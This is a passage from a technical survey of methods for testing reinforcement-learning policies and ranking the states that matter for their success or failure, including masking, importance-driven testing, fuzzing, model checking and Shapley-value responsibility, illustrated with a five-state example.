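Replacing one decision at a time can fail when one decision backs up another. Suppose that "right" at J led to a second junction, K, where the policy turns back to G and the default action leads to F. If we replace only the decision at J, the agent reaches K and still gets to G. If we replace only the decision at K, the outcome doesn't change, because the policy never goes there. Both decisions have an effect of 0, although the agent fails whenever it takes the default at both.

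Fault localisation would detect them. With a mutation rate of 0.5, half of the 250 runs that replaced the decision at J would also replace the one at K, and those 125 would fail. J's Ochiai score would be 0.82 and K's would be 1, both higher than C's 0.67. Replacing decisions jointly is therefore better for finding out how many errors a policy can survive, while replacing them one at a time is better for measuring the effect of a single error.

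### Groups of decisions

Levin and Chockler (2023), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, doubt that any single state matters much in a complex task, so they look for groups of states. They collect two sets of runs. In the first, they replace most of the agent's decisions with the default action and record which ones they left unchanged in the runs that still succeeded. In the second, they replace only a few decisions and record which ones they replaced in the runs that failed.

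Each recorded group becomes a list of numbers, with one entry per state. States outside the group get 0. If the group was enough for success, its states get a positive number that grows with the reward. If replacing the group's decisions caused failure, its states get a negative number. States that appear in many groups get entries closer to 0. Levin and Chockler apply principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of entries that account for most of the variation in the data. The states with the largest weights in each leading combination form a cluster. To rank the clusters, they keep the policy's decisions in one cluster at a time, use the default everywhere else, and measure the reward.

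In the two-junction version of the example, the second set of runs would repeatedly record J and K together, because failure at K requires replacing both. The clusters should capture this kind of pattern.

The results were mixed. In the Atari games Bowling and Krull, all three versions of the clustering recovered reward with fewer states than fault localisation did. In Krull, one version also beat every other ranking when Levin and Chockler counted steps instead of states. In Bowling, visit frequency needed fewer states than any version of the clustering. By step count, one version reached 80% of the original reward slightly before visit frequency did, but visit frequency reached 95% first. Levin and Chockler chose these two games because they suited the method best. In many others, clustering beat only one of the two older rankings, and they recommend trying several methods on each policy.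 Visit frequency seems to work better for pruning policies than Pouget and colleagues' results suggest, though it still doesn't measure whether a decision matters.

Shapley values treat the problem of groups more systematically, by averaging what a state adds to every possible group of other states.

### Learned masks

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network to find the decisions that are safe to replace, rather than replacing decisions at random. In each state, this network either lets the agent act or forces it to take a random action. It is trained to keep the agent's expected reward as close as possible to what it was without interference. The critical states are those where the network lets the agent act.

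*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the training by assuming that a random action is, on average, never better than the policy's own. Random actions then cannot raise the expected reward, so it is enough to train the mask to maximise the masked agent's reward. The mask could do this by never replacing an action, so the method adds a bonus, α, for every step at which the mask substitutes a random one. A state's importance is the probability that the trained mask keeps the policy's own action there.

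An ideal mask replaces a decision only if the bonus α is larger than the resulting loss in expected reward. A random action at J lowers expected reward by 0.5, so the mask replaces that decision only if α is more than 0.5. At C and A a random action doesn't lower expected reward, so the mask replaces the decision for any positive α. With α at 0.1, J would have importance 1 and the other two 0. With α at 0.6, all three would have 0. In the version with two junctions, the ideal mask at α = 0.1 would randomise at J and leave K alone, since that earns the bonus at J without risking failure. J would then look unimportant because the decision at K can still prevent failure after a wrong action at J.

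The assumption behind the simpler training matters when the aim is to find faults. If the policy picked the action right at J, a random action there would raise A's safety probability from 0.45 to 0.7. The *RICE* mask would therefore randomize the action at J and mark J as unimportant. The original objective counts any change in reward, up or down, so it would discourage the mask from randomizing there.

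Cheng and colleagues found that *StateMask* identified critical states more faithfully than earlier methods. They also used it to attack agents and to correct the agents' mistakes. The simpler mask was about as faithful as *StateMask* and took less time to train. They tested the simpler mask on four simulated robot-movement tasks and on agents for cryptocurrency mining, network defence, driving and altering malware.

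In *RICE*, the ranking also guides further training. The method runs the policy, finds the most critical state in the run, and sometimes restarts the agent from there so that it can explore alternatives. Agents that restarted only from critical states tended to overfit to them, so the method mixes these restarts with ordinary ones. Agents trained this way improved more than agents that restarted from random states in the same policy's runs. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on pruning. It shows that the critical states are good places to learn from, though not necessarily where the agent is most likely to fail.

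Training a mask takes many runs, and the mask can only rate states that the agent reaches. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) criticises the original method for its heavy computation and limited exploration, and proposes a version in which several agents share what they learn about masked states.

Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, use only recordings. Their Deep State Identifier learns to predict the total reward of a run from a video of it, then uses a mask to find the parts of the video on which the prediction depends. It can therefore be used to study agents that researchers can't run, such as a person in a video. But the mask only hides frames from the predictor and doesn't change what the agent does. A frame can therefore be marked critical because it reveals how the run will end, even if no decision at that moment could have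 changed the ending, as when a car is sliding towards a wall. Only an experiment that changes the agent's action can distinguish such frames from those where the decision affects the outcome.

### Several random actions in a row

A single wrong action may be harmless even where a series of them would be fatal. A score called true criticality accounts for this by measuring the expected reward the agent loses if it takes n random actions in a row from a given state before returning to its policy. With n = 1, it equals McNamee and Chockler's effect measured from the state itself, so it is 0.5 at J and 0 at C and A.

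With n = 2, the true criticality of A rises to 0.25, while that of C stays at 0. A has only one action, so randomizing the first step changes nothing, but the second step is now random too. Half of the runs then go through J and choose between left and right at random, which lowers the safety probability from 0.95 to 0.7. The score measures how sensitive the outcome is to errors from a state onward, so it can give a warning before the agent reaches the state where the decision matters.

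A state's safety margin is the largest number of random actions the agent can take from that state while the loss stays, with high confidence, within some tolerance. Going by expected loss alone, with a tolerance of 0.1, the margin is 0 at J and 1 at A. It is unlimited at C, because random actions there never cause any additional loss. That doesn't make C safe, since the margin measures only the loss that random actions would add.

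Measuring true criticality takes many simulated runs from each state, which is too slow for a deployed agent. A monitor can instead use a proxy criticality, a quicker measurement that tends to rise and fall with the true one. The operator compares the two in simulation beforehand to work out which margin goes with each proxy value. The action-value spread is one candidate, but it is 0 at both A and C. A monitor using it would have to give both states the same margin, even though two random actions lower the expected return by 0.25 from A but not at all from C.

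## Choosing which states to test

A tester who replaces a policy's decisions and observes the outcome learns nothing about states that no run visits. With a model of the environment, the tester can rank every state and work out what the policy's choices in a few states imply for the rest. Pranger and colleagues call this importance-driven testing. The tester starts by treating the policy as completely unknown, then queries it in the states where the answer could matter most. Querying the policy means giving it a state and noting the action it picks.

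### How importance-driven testing works

The tester needs an MDP of the environment, a safety property, a required safety probability (the threshold) and a policy that always picks the same action in the same state. The test proceeds in rounds:

1. For every state, compute two safety estimates. The optimistic estimate is the highest safety probability that any policy could achieve from that state, and the pessimistic estimate is the lowest.
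2. Class a state as safe if its pessimistic estimate reaches the threshold, and as failing if its optimistic estimate falls short of it. All other states remain undecided.
3. Stop if the two estimates are almost equal in every state, or if the testing budget has run out.
4. Rank the states by how much a decision there could change the optimistic estimate.
5. Query the policy in the m highest-ranked states.
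6. In those states, delete every action that the policy did not pick. Start the next round with the smaller model.

Step 4 ranks states by the spread in action values across the actions still available in each state, assuming that the agent then acts as safely as the current model allows. These values change from round to round as the model loses actions. Value iteration computes the optimistic estimate using the best action in each state and the pessimistic estimate using the worst, rather than using the policy's own action.

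A pessimistic estimate above the threshold proves that the policy is safe from that state, even if the tester hasn't queried most of the states that a run might pass through. The estimate assumes the worst available action in every unqueried state. The tester deletes only actions that the policy doesn't take, so the model always allows the policy's own actions, and the policy's true safety probability can't be lower than the estimate. By the same reasoning, an optimistic estimate below the threshold proves that the policy fails.

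Each round of queries can only raise the pessimistic estimates and lower the optimistic ones. If the tester queried every state, only the induced Markov chain would remain and the two estimates would be equal, so the procedure always ends.

### One query settles the example

Before any query, the five-state example looks like this:

| State | Pessimistic estimate | Optimistic estimate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
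| A | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0 |
| J | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The pessimistic estimate for A assumes that the policy picks right at J. J is the only state with a rank above 0, so the tester queries the policy there and learns that it picks left. Deleting "right" raises J's pessimistic estimate to 1 and A's to 0.95. Both estimates now agree in every state. The tester doesn't have to query C, because slow and fast are equally safe there. With a threshold of 0.95, A and J pass and C fails.

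Now suppose the required safety probability is 0.99. The optimistic estimates for A and C are 0.95 and 0.9, so both states fail in the first round, before any query, although both rank 0. A tester who looked only at the top of the ranking would check J and see that the policy chooses correctly there, and might well stop without finding the danger at A and C.

The policy did not cause these two failures. The first round's optimistic estimate is the best result any policy could achieve, so a state that fails in that round would fail under every policy. A state that fails only in a later round fails because of the policy's choices. Testers should keep the first round's estimates so they can distinguish flaws in the policy from hazards in the environment.

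Recomputing the ranking matters when a later decision can correct an earlier one. Suppose again that "right" at J leads to a second junction, K, where the agent can turn back to G or go on to F. At first J ranks 0, because the agent can still turn back at K, and K ranks 1. If the policy turns back at K, J is safe whatever the policy does at J. If it goes on to F, the value of "right" at J drops to 0, and J tops the ranking in the next round. Pranger and colleagues describe this as a growing frontier, with the unsafe region spreading backwards from the hazard until it includes every state where the policy behaves unsafely.

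The ranking can still hide the combined effect of many small errors. For example, a corridor might have 100 states, each with a safe step and a careless step that fails with probability 0.01. Each state ranks only 0.01, but an agent that is careless all the way gets through with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. In their experiments, Pranger and colleagues did not query states that ranked close to 0. Doing the same here could leave the entrance undecided, with estimates of 0.37 and 1, though the tester could at least see from the wide gap that something was unresolved.

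Pranger and colleagues call their test selection optimal because the tester always queries the states most critical for safety. That is true by their definition of rank, but it doesn't guarantee the fewest possible queries. A junction that every run passes through and one that hardly any run reaches can both rank 1, although querying the busy junction would settle far more states.

### What the experiments found

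In the smallest experiment, an agent had to cross a grid of 49 cells to a goal without touching lava. It could face four ways, which makes 196 states. Slippery tiles surrounded the lava, and a step forward on one of them succeeded only a third of the time. The threshold was 1, so any chance of touching lava counted as failing. After 33 queries in five rounds, Pranger and colleagues had classed all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as failing. When they used the same model but queried states in random order, they had to query almost all of them.

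That policy had always started training from the same position. A second policy, trained from random positions, passed after a single round in every state from which safety was possible. This difference is useful to know because the two policies might look equally good to someone who watched them only from the usual start.

The drone experiment had 25,517 states and five noise levels, representing how strongly wind disturbs the drone. Its policies came from a method designed to produce safe ones. At the three lowest noise levels, the policies were safe in every state where a safe option existed. At the two highest, the test found 15 and 775 states where the policy was unsafe even though a safe option existed. Random testing with 50,000 queries produced an average of 613 and 1,120 failed tests at those two levels, but a test may fail because of a bad decision, bad luck or a starting position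 with no safe option.

| Noise level | Time with ranking (seconds) | Time with random order (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 269 | 1,793 |
| 0.25 | 320 | 2,227 |
| 0.5 | 1,264 | 2,570 |
| 0.75 | 1,383 | 2,844 |
| 1.0 | 2,422 | 4,016 |

The ranking made the test about seven times as fast at the two lowest levels but less than twice as fast at the highest, presumably because decisions matter in more places when the wind is strong. In the 269-second run, the queries took only about 0.02 seconds in total, so the ranking saved time mainly by reducing the work around them. When queries are that fast, it might be simpler to query every state at once and check the resulting chain, an option that Pranger and colleagues did not include in their comparison. The ranking is more useful when each query takes a lot of time or effort, for example when somebody has to stage the situation with a real machine.

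They also adapted the method to test performance, using expected reward instead of the safety probability. On a map of part of Barcelona with 426 states, an agent had to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps without driving the wrong way down one-way streets. The test found wrong decisions at several crossings, and took 25 seconds with the ranking and 37 without it. For a second policy, which was optimal everywhere, the ranking saved no time.

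Pranger and colleagues' model of the Atari game Skiing has about 2.2 million states, too many to test every high-ranked one. They therefore grouped similar states with a rank above 0.8 into clusters and ran the policy from a random 20% of the states in each. If any of these runs ended in a collision, every state in the cluster counted as failing; otherwise, every state counted as passing. With clusters of about 25 states, this cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, roughly as expected from testing a fifth of the states. The total time fell from 127 minutes to 86. Larger clusters saved fewer tests because a single failure marked more harmless states as unsafe, and later rounds then had to test around a larger unsafe region.

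Clustering is reasonable for finding where a policy is weak, but only the version without clusters can prove that the policy is safe. If one state in a cluster of 25 is bad and the tester tries five at random, there is an 80% chance of missing it. The policy may also happen to survive a test run.

Even that certificate has two strong requirements. The tester needs a finite model that is accurate and small enough to check repeatedly. If the real tiles are more slippery than the modelled ones, the proof gives little assurance about the real agent. The policy must also be deterministic, because a single query to a randomised policy reveals only one of the actions it might take. Pranger and colleagues plan to extend the method to randomised policies.

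### With a simulator but no model

Many environments come as a simulator rather than a list of transition probabilities. The tester can then only run the policy and must find starting states likely to expose its faults.

One approach is to test states where failure is close but still avoidable. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, call a state a boundary state if some policy has a chance of avoiding failure from there, but an available action can lead to a state from which failure is certain. In the five-state example, J and C are both boundary states, so C gets a test even though it ranks 0 in importance-driven testing. About one test in ten at C would fail, but the tester would not learn from this that every policy fails equally often there.

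Tappler and colleagues find boundary states with a depth-first search, which tries one action after another and backtracks whenever it hits a failure. The search stops when it finds a path that completes the task. The boundary states are the states on this path from which the search had to backtrack. For each one, the tester replays the recorded actions up to that state and then hands control to the policy.

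In Super Mario Bros., the policy took over for 40 steps, and each test ran ten times. The agent with the most moves available failed in about 38% of the tests, compared with 10% for an agent that could only run and jump to the right. Tests that began slightly before or after a boundary state exposed failures that tests starting at the boundary states had missed. The search took minutes on a laptop, whereas training had taken days on a computer cluster.

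This approach suits games and simulators in which one path passes most of the hazards. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), objects that the path must come close to every kind of danger, which is unlikely in a complex environment. The search can miss states even in a simple environment. If it tries left before right at J, it reaches G and stops without recording J.

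Rare outcomes are also a problem, because the search must repeat each action often enough to see every possible outcome. It needs 22 repetitions to have a 90% chance of seeing an outcome of probability 0.1, and about 2,300 for an outcome of probability 0.001.

Fuzzing, which feeds software large numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, requires no successful path. For a policy, the input is usually the starting situation, such as the positions of the cars and the weather in a driving simulator. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods with random testing on three tasks: a car climbing out of a valley, a two-legged walker, and the driving simulator CARLA. MDPFuzz, which gets through tests quickly, found the most crashes, while SeqDivFuzz, which cuts short runs that resemble earlier ones, found more varied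 crashes. Random testing did better than many of the fuzzing methods on simple tasks, so it is worth trying first.

Crash counts alone are a poor guide, because a fuzzer can find the same fault repeatedly. Kang and colleagues used the crashes to retrain agents, which made most of the agents more robust, and to train monitors that usually recognised dangerous situations with over 95% accuracy.

### Whose fault is a failed test?

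Without an optimistic estimate, testers can't easily tell a bad decision from an impossible situation. Kang and colleagues count a crash only if a separately trained, very reliable policy succeeds from the same start. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of policies and keeps a test only if at least one passes it. Betten and colleagues applied this check to failures that MDPFuzz had found in four simplified Atari games. In Seaquest, 89% of the failures proved solvable, but in Space Invaders only 38% did. A better policy might solve the others, but Betten and colleagues suspect that many are unsolvable.

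These checks are less reliable when outcomes depend on chance. If the policy under test falls at C, a second policy will usually get through from the same start, which makes bad luck look like a bad decision. Betten and colleagues partly avoid this by fixing the simulator's random numbers in each test, but another policy might still pass only because the same random draw gives its action a different outcome. With a model, the optimistic estimate of 0.9 would show that no policy can do better.

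Using several policies also makes the tests reusable. Most testing methods look for the weaknesses of one policy. In Breakout, the failures that MDPFuzz found in a single policy defeated only about 24% of 20 other strong policies, compared with 88% in Space Invaders. Betten and colleagues score each test by the share of policies that fail it. When they used 15 policies to choose from the same failures, the average failure rate of the other 20 rose by 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the game. The amount of testing grows in proportion to the number of policies, while each extra policy improves the tests by less.

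The method also sorts the tests into niches by how varied and how confident the policies' behaviour is, and keeps only the hardest test in each. Without niches, the hardest tests can be nearly identical. In Space Invaders, the 2,500 hardest tests covered only about 2.3 distinct observations per test, compared with about 31 when niches were used. A reusable test set suits a team that trains many policies for the same task, but a team with one finished policy is better off looking for that policy's own faults.

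A policy can also act badly without failing. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, define a bug state as any state where the policy earns less reward than it could. The best possible reward is usually unknown, so they compare a state with an easier version of it, such as the same road with one fewer obstacle. Anything that works in the harder state also works in the easier one. If the policy earns less in the easier state in every one of several paired runs, they count the easier state as a bug state. With ten paired runs, luck alone would produce this result at most about once in a thousand times.

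Eniser and colleagues then used bug states as extra starting points in training. They report clearly positive results on two of six simulated tasks, mildly positive results on two and mixed results on two. The method is a good choice when it is obvious what makes a situation easier. It can't detect a policy that does equally badly in the original state and the easier one.

### With logs of past runs

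Logs can also provide a benchmark for a policy's performance. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) fuzz an agent to find crashes and log every run. They then train a second agent, the challenger, on these logs alone. Whenever the challenger earns more reward from the same starting state, they report a fault in the original agent. They found an average of 2,518 such faults in each of five environments.

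This total includes trivial faults because any difference in reward counted. He and colleagues also assume that neither the agent nor the environment behaves randomly. Otherwise, the challenger could win by luck. They suggest that if the challenger never wins, the original must be close to optimal. That conclusion seems too strong, since a challenger that has learned only from the original's runs may well share its blind spots. Their method is most useful to someone who already has logs from safety testing and wants a list of cases that the policy could handle better.

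Logs can also be used to build a model when none is available. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) groups similar logged states and estimates from the logs how often the agent moves between groups. This produces a small graph that the model checker Storm can analyse. If Storm finds no violation of the safety property, the method runs the policy from the logged states with the highest estimated risk, altering those states to reach situations that the logs hardly cover.

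On two navigation tasks and a simulation of insulin dosing, Storm found 5 to 11 violations per task. The search, which Le and colleagues ran for comparison, found 94 and 86 on the navigation tasks. Some of these may be false alarms, because the search counts a violation whenever a learned risk estimate exceeds a limit. On the insulin task, a competing fuzzer found more violations (100), but they were more similar to the logged runs.

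Le and colleagues regard a violation found by Storm as certain proof that the policy is unsafe, but the graph is too rough to prove this. In the insulin task, the graph preserved the policy's action in only 37% of the groups. Any such violation should therefore be confirmed with an actual run.

Finding no violations is even weaker evidence. When Le and colleagues added a fallback policy that takes over in risky moments, Storm no longer found any violations on the navigation tasks, while the search still found 63 and 57. They prove a limit on the probability of missing a violation, but the proof assumes that the graph contains or flags every route to failure, that the risk estimates are nearly correct everywhere and that the method reliably recognises unfamiliar situations. These assumptions would be hard to confirm without an accurate model. The method is best for choosing where to use a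 small number of simulated runs when logs are plentiful.

### Checking everything the policy can reach

If a full model is available and querying the policy takes little compute, the tester may not need a ranking to decide where to test. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies a tool that begins at the start state, queries the policy for an action, adds every state that action could lead to, and repeats this for each added state until there are no new ones. This builds the part of the induced Markov chain that the policy can reach. Storm then computes the probability of failure from the start state.

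Gross tested a policy for maintaining three bridges over 20 years on a limited budget. Each year, the policy decided whether to leave each bridge alone, repair it or replace it. The full MDP had 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions, while the chain produced by the policy had 27,856 states and about 227,000 transitions. Checking the chain took 51 seconds. The probability that at least one bridge failed was 3.55% under this policy and 0% under the best possible policy. The deterioration rates were artificial, so the figures don't apply to real bridges, but they show that a trained policy can carry an avoidable risk.

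Gross could compute the 0% only because the full MDP was small enough to check. In a larger problem, the policy's Markov chain might be small enough to check even if the full MDP was not. The tester would then know how likely the policy was to fail, but not whether another policy could do better.

The chain covers only what can happen from the chosen start. Importance-driven testing gives a verdict for every state in the model, so it is preferable if the agent might end up somewhere unexpected, as the gridworld policy trained from a single position did. When the start is fixed and queries take little compute, building the chain is simpler and gives an exact probability, but it requires a deterministic policy and a finite model.

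A policy can be optimal in a model and still be open to doubt. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) examines a sepsis treatment policy that achieved the highest possible survival probability in a model built from about 17,000 patient records. Further analysis indicated that the policy relied mainly on the doses it had already given rather than on the patient's condition. Gross warns that this reliance may not generalize to patients outside the data.

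The chain also omits the actions that the policy rejected. In the five-state example, it would include the fall from C to F and give the correct failure probability of 0.05 from A, but J would have only one exit, so the chain would not show that the decision there mattered. To recover this information, Gross replaces one action with another wherever the policy picks the first, then rebuilds and rechecks the chain. Replacing left with right would raise the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.55. For the bridges, Gross also changed the policy's observations. When they always indicated the last four years of the plan, the probability of failure rose to 7.5%. This suggests that the policy neglects maintenance towards the end, when a later collapse would no longer reduce its reward.

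## Ranking states by their part in success or failure

After finding that a policy fails with probability 0.05, a tester can check which states the failing runs pass through. Ranking states this way can give very different results from ranking them by comparing actions. A related approach identifies the states whose choices a safety guarantee depends on and divides the responsibility among them.

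### States on the way to the target

Brázdil and colleagues define the importance of a state s as

Imp(s) = the probability that a run visits s, given that it reaches the target

In the five-state example, with F as the target, C and A score 1 and J scores 0. With G as the target, A still scores 1, J scores 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.53 and C scores 0.45 / 0.95 = 0.47.

Brázdil and colleagues study policies that can have hundreds of thousands of entries and typically steer towards an error, as a worst-case environment might. They compress each policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that classifies an action as good or bad. To get training data, they simulate 10,000 runs that reach the target and add a state's actions once for every run that visits it, so a state on every run appears 10,000 times and a state on one run in a thousand appears ten times. The learning algorithm merges branches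 with too few examples, so the decisions in rare states tend to disappear first. Brázdil and colleagues prune each tree as far as they can while keeping its probability of reaching the target within 1% of the best possible.

| Model | States in the model | States in the policy's list | Nodes in a binary decision diagram | Nodes in the decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FireWire network | 481,136 | 479,834 | 4,233 | 1 |
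| Investor | 35,893 | 28,151 | 783 | 27 |
| Choosing IP addresses | 89,586 | 60,463 | 409 | 7 |
| Mutual exclusion | about 10^13 | 1,894 | 646 | 19 |

A binary decision diagram is a compressed but exact form of the list. The mutual exclusion model was too big to fit in memory, so its policy came from a method that explores only part of it.

Trees this small are easy to read. The seven-node tree shows that an IP address conflict can remain unresolved if the network detects it too late. The single node for FireWire means that any action works, because the network always reaches its target configuration.

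The importance scores account for only part of these reductions. When Brázdil and colleagues added each visited state only once, the investor tree grew from 27 nodes to 37, but the mutual exclusion tree shrank from 19 to 17 and the other two stayed the same. Restricting the data to runs that reached the target also mattered. With neither the restriction nor the scores, they got no tree for mutual exclusion.

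Simulations can also miss states that matter, and pruning can remove too much. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) therefore class this method as "aggressive" in *dtControl 2+ε*. Their program first makes harmless reductions, such as leaving out states the policy never reaches. It can then try aggressive ones, because the model checker Storm tests the tree before the program returns it. In one example, a robot crosses a hillside and slides south 10% of the time. An exact tree for its policy had 33 nodes, and the harmless reductions cut it to 21. Allowing the probability of success to fall by 0.001 cut it to five. Under the five-node tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, then right, then down.

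With an allowance of 0.01, a single action was good enough in nearly half of the benchmarks that Kinská and colleagues tried. But a small allowance can still be large compared with the probability of a rare failure. In the IP address model, the probability of the error is at most 0.009, so every policy is within 0.01 of the best.

A high importance score, such as A's, doesn't show that a state makes failure more likely. In *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*, Baier, Funke and colleagues (2022) address this by requiring that a visit to a cause raise the probability of failure. Under the example's policy, that probability is 0.1 after a visit to C and 0.05 overall, so C qualifies. A doesn't, because a visit to A doesn't raise the probability. They define recall as the share of failures that a set of states precedes, and precision as the probability that a visit to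 the set leads to failure. C has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, so a visit to C precedes every failure but is a poor predictor of one.

Their full definition is stricter because it requires the probability to rise under every policy that can reach the cause. If the policy picked right at J, the overall probability of failure would be 0.55, and a visit to C would lower it to 0.1. No set of states in the example is a cause by this definition. For judging one particular policy, applying the test to the induced Markov chain seems more useful. *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (2025) extends recall to models with uncertain transition probabilities.

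### The Shapley value

Some guarantees depend on several states at once, which makes it hard to say how much each state contributes. Economists face the same problem when people earn money together, and the Shapley value is a standard way to divide the earnings.

Suppose one person has a left glove and two others have a right glove each. A pair sells for €6, and a single glove is worthless. The three arrive in random order, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises what the group can earn. The owner of the left glove adds €6 unless they arrive first, so they receive an average of 2/3 × 6 = €4. Each of the others adds €6 only when they arrive second, right after the owner of the left glove. This happens in one order out of six, so they receive an average of €1 each.

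In general, write v(S) for what a group S can achieve without the others:

Shapley value of player i = the average, over all orders, of v(i and everyone before i) − v(everyone before i)

The values always add up to the difference between what all the players can achieve together and what an empty group achieves.

### Handing states to an adversary

In *Responsibility and verification*, Mascle, Baier and colleagues (2021) treat the states of a system as players in a game. To value a group of states, they let a friendly player make the choices in that group and an adversary make them in the rest. The group has value 1 if the friendly player can guarantee the required property, and 0 otherwise. A state's importance value is its Shapley value in this game. If the friendly player hands the states to the adversary one by one in random order, this value is the probability that the guarantee is lost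 when that state is handed over.

In an example from Mascle and colleagues, a system must keep testing a server forever and see only finitely many wrong answers. The server can prevent this by answering wrongly, and the waiting state "ok" can prevent it by never starting another test. Each has importance 1/2. They then add a backup server. The property now requires control of "ok" and any two of the main server, the backup and the state "check", which picks a server. The importance of "ok" stays at 1/2, while the other three get 1/6 each. An older measure, the degree of responsibility, depends only on the smallest group in which a state makes a difference. A version adapted to this game would give all four states 1/3, even though losing "ok" alone is enough to break the system.

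These systems have no random transitions, but *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) describes a version for MDPs, in which the value of a group of states is the highest safety probability that the friendly player can guarantee by controlling that group. In the five-state example, this probability is 0.95 if the friendly player controls J and 0.45 if the adversary does, because the adversary picks right. Controlling A or C doesn't change the probability, so J receives 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 in every order, and A and C receive 0.

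A state with only one available action always receives 0. The adversary has to take the same action there as the friendly player would, so adding the state to a group never changes the group's value. No state's share includes the 0.05 probability of failure that remains under the best policy. Baier and colleagues also describe a value related to the Shapley value that can assign shares to transition probabilities.

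The importance value gives credit to decisions that back each other up. One version of the example has a second junction, K, where the agent can still turn back after going right at J. Replacing one decision at a time gave both junctions an effect of 0. Friendly control of either junction guarantees 0.95, so under the importance value, whichever joins the group first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. On average, J and K receive 0.25 each.

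Like the action-value spread, this score depends on the worst available action, so adding a "jump off the edge" action at C would raise C's share from 0 to 0.45. The score also does not depend on what the policy does, so it is more useful for deciding which parts of a system need the most care than for finding a policy's mistakes.

### Starting from one failure

Measures that depend only on the model describe forward responsibility. Backward responsibility starts from one observed failure and divides the responsibility for it among the states. Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices*, calculate it as follows:

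1. Take a run that ended in failure.
2. Choose a group of states and let a friendly player make new choices in them.
3. In every other state on the run, keep the choice that led to the failure.
4. Decide who controls the states that are neither on the run nor in the group. The optimistic version gives them to the friendly player, and the pessimistic version gives them to an adversary.
5. Give the group value 1 if the friendly player can now avoid the failure, and 0 otherwise.
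6. Repeat this for every group and compute the Shapley values.

They illustrate this with a railway. The first switch sends a train to one of two others, each of which can send it to its destination or onto an unfinished line. Suppose an accident occurs at the second switch. The second switch could have prevented it on its own, while the first could have prevented it only if the third had then sent the train to its destination. In the pessimistic version, the second switch gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each. The optimistic version assumes that the third switch would have sent the train the right way, so the first and second get 1/2 each and the third gets 0.

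The five-state example has the same layout, with A as the first switch, C as the second and J as the third. For the failing run through C, the pessimistic values are therefore 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and J. But the method cannot represent chance, so it treats the random outcomes at A and C as choices. C's 2/3 reflects a slip that neither slow nor fast could have ruled out, so it is not a sign of a bad decision. The forward calculation gives each of the three states 1/3 if it also treats chance as choice, but assigns all the responsibility to J if it keeps the probabilities. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for chance, but it assigns responsibility to players rather than to states.

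The optimistic version gives the same value to every state that could have prevented the failure on its own, and 0 to the rest. This helps find the point of no return, such as the last position in a lost game of Peg Solitaire from which the player could still have won. The pessimistic version can also rank states. In a model of Dresden Central Station, where a train had arrived at the wrong platform, one switch got 3/4 because it could have corrected the route on its own, while three others got 1/12 each because all three would have had to change together.

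The ranking is expensive to compute. For safety properties, the difficulty is as follows:

| Problem | Forward | Backward, optimistic | Backward, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a state have any responsibility? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| How much does it have? | #P-complete | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

In practice, "NP-complete" means that the worst cases take exponential time. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions and are at least as hard. Each extra state doubles the number of groups the exact algorithm has to handle, so Baier and colleagues also estimate the values from random groups. For a model with 1,198 states, a minute of sampling gave values with a standard deviation of about 0.002. The values must add up to 1, so a total well below 1 means the sample was too small, as happened with a file-transfer model of 5,192 states. When they grouped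 that model's states by the piece of the file in transit, one second of sampling was enough. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) similarly assigns responsibility to actors, each of which controls several states.

*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to other requirements, such as reaching a target or returning to some state infinitely often. For both, a polynomial-time method can find the responsible states in the optimistic version, but the pessimistic version stays as hard as before. When a state must recur forever, optimistic values can also differ between responsible states, because two states may have to act together to create a loop. Another new algorithm narrows down the set of responsible states. It can be several orders of magnitude faster when a large model has few of them, but it doesn't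 calculate how responsible each one is.

### Safe zones

A tester may also want to know which states a policy normally visits. Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, look for a small set of states that most runs never leave. The escape probability of a set is the probability that a run visits any state outside it. The best safe zone is the smallest set whose escape probability is within a given limit. In the five-state example, a limit of 0.05 requires every state except F, while A, J and G are enough for a limit of 0.5.

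The name is misleading because "safe" here only means "usual". If the policy chose to go right at J, the best zone for a limit of 0.5 would be A, J and F, which includes the failure state. But if a tester can show that no run fails while it stays inside the zone, the probability of failure can't exceed the escape probability. Cohen and colleagues suggest testing a factory robot in the states of its zone and alerting an operator whenever it leaves them.

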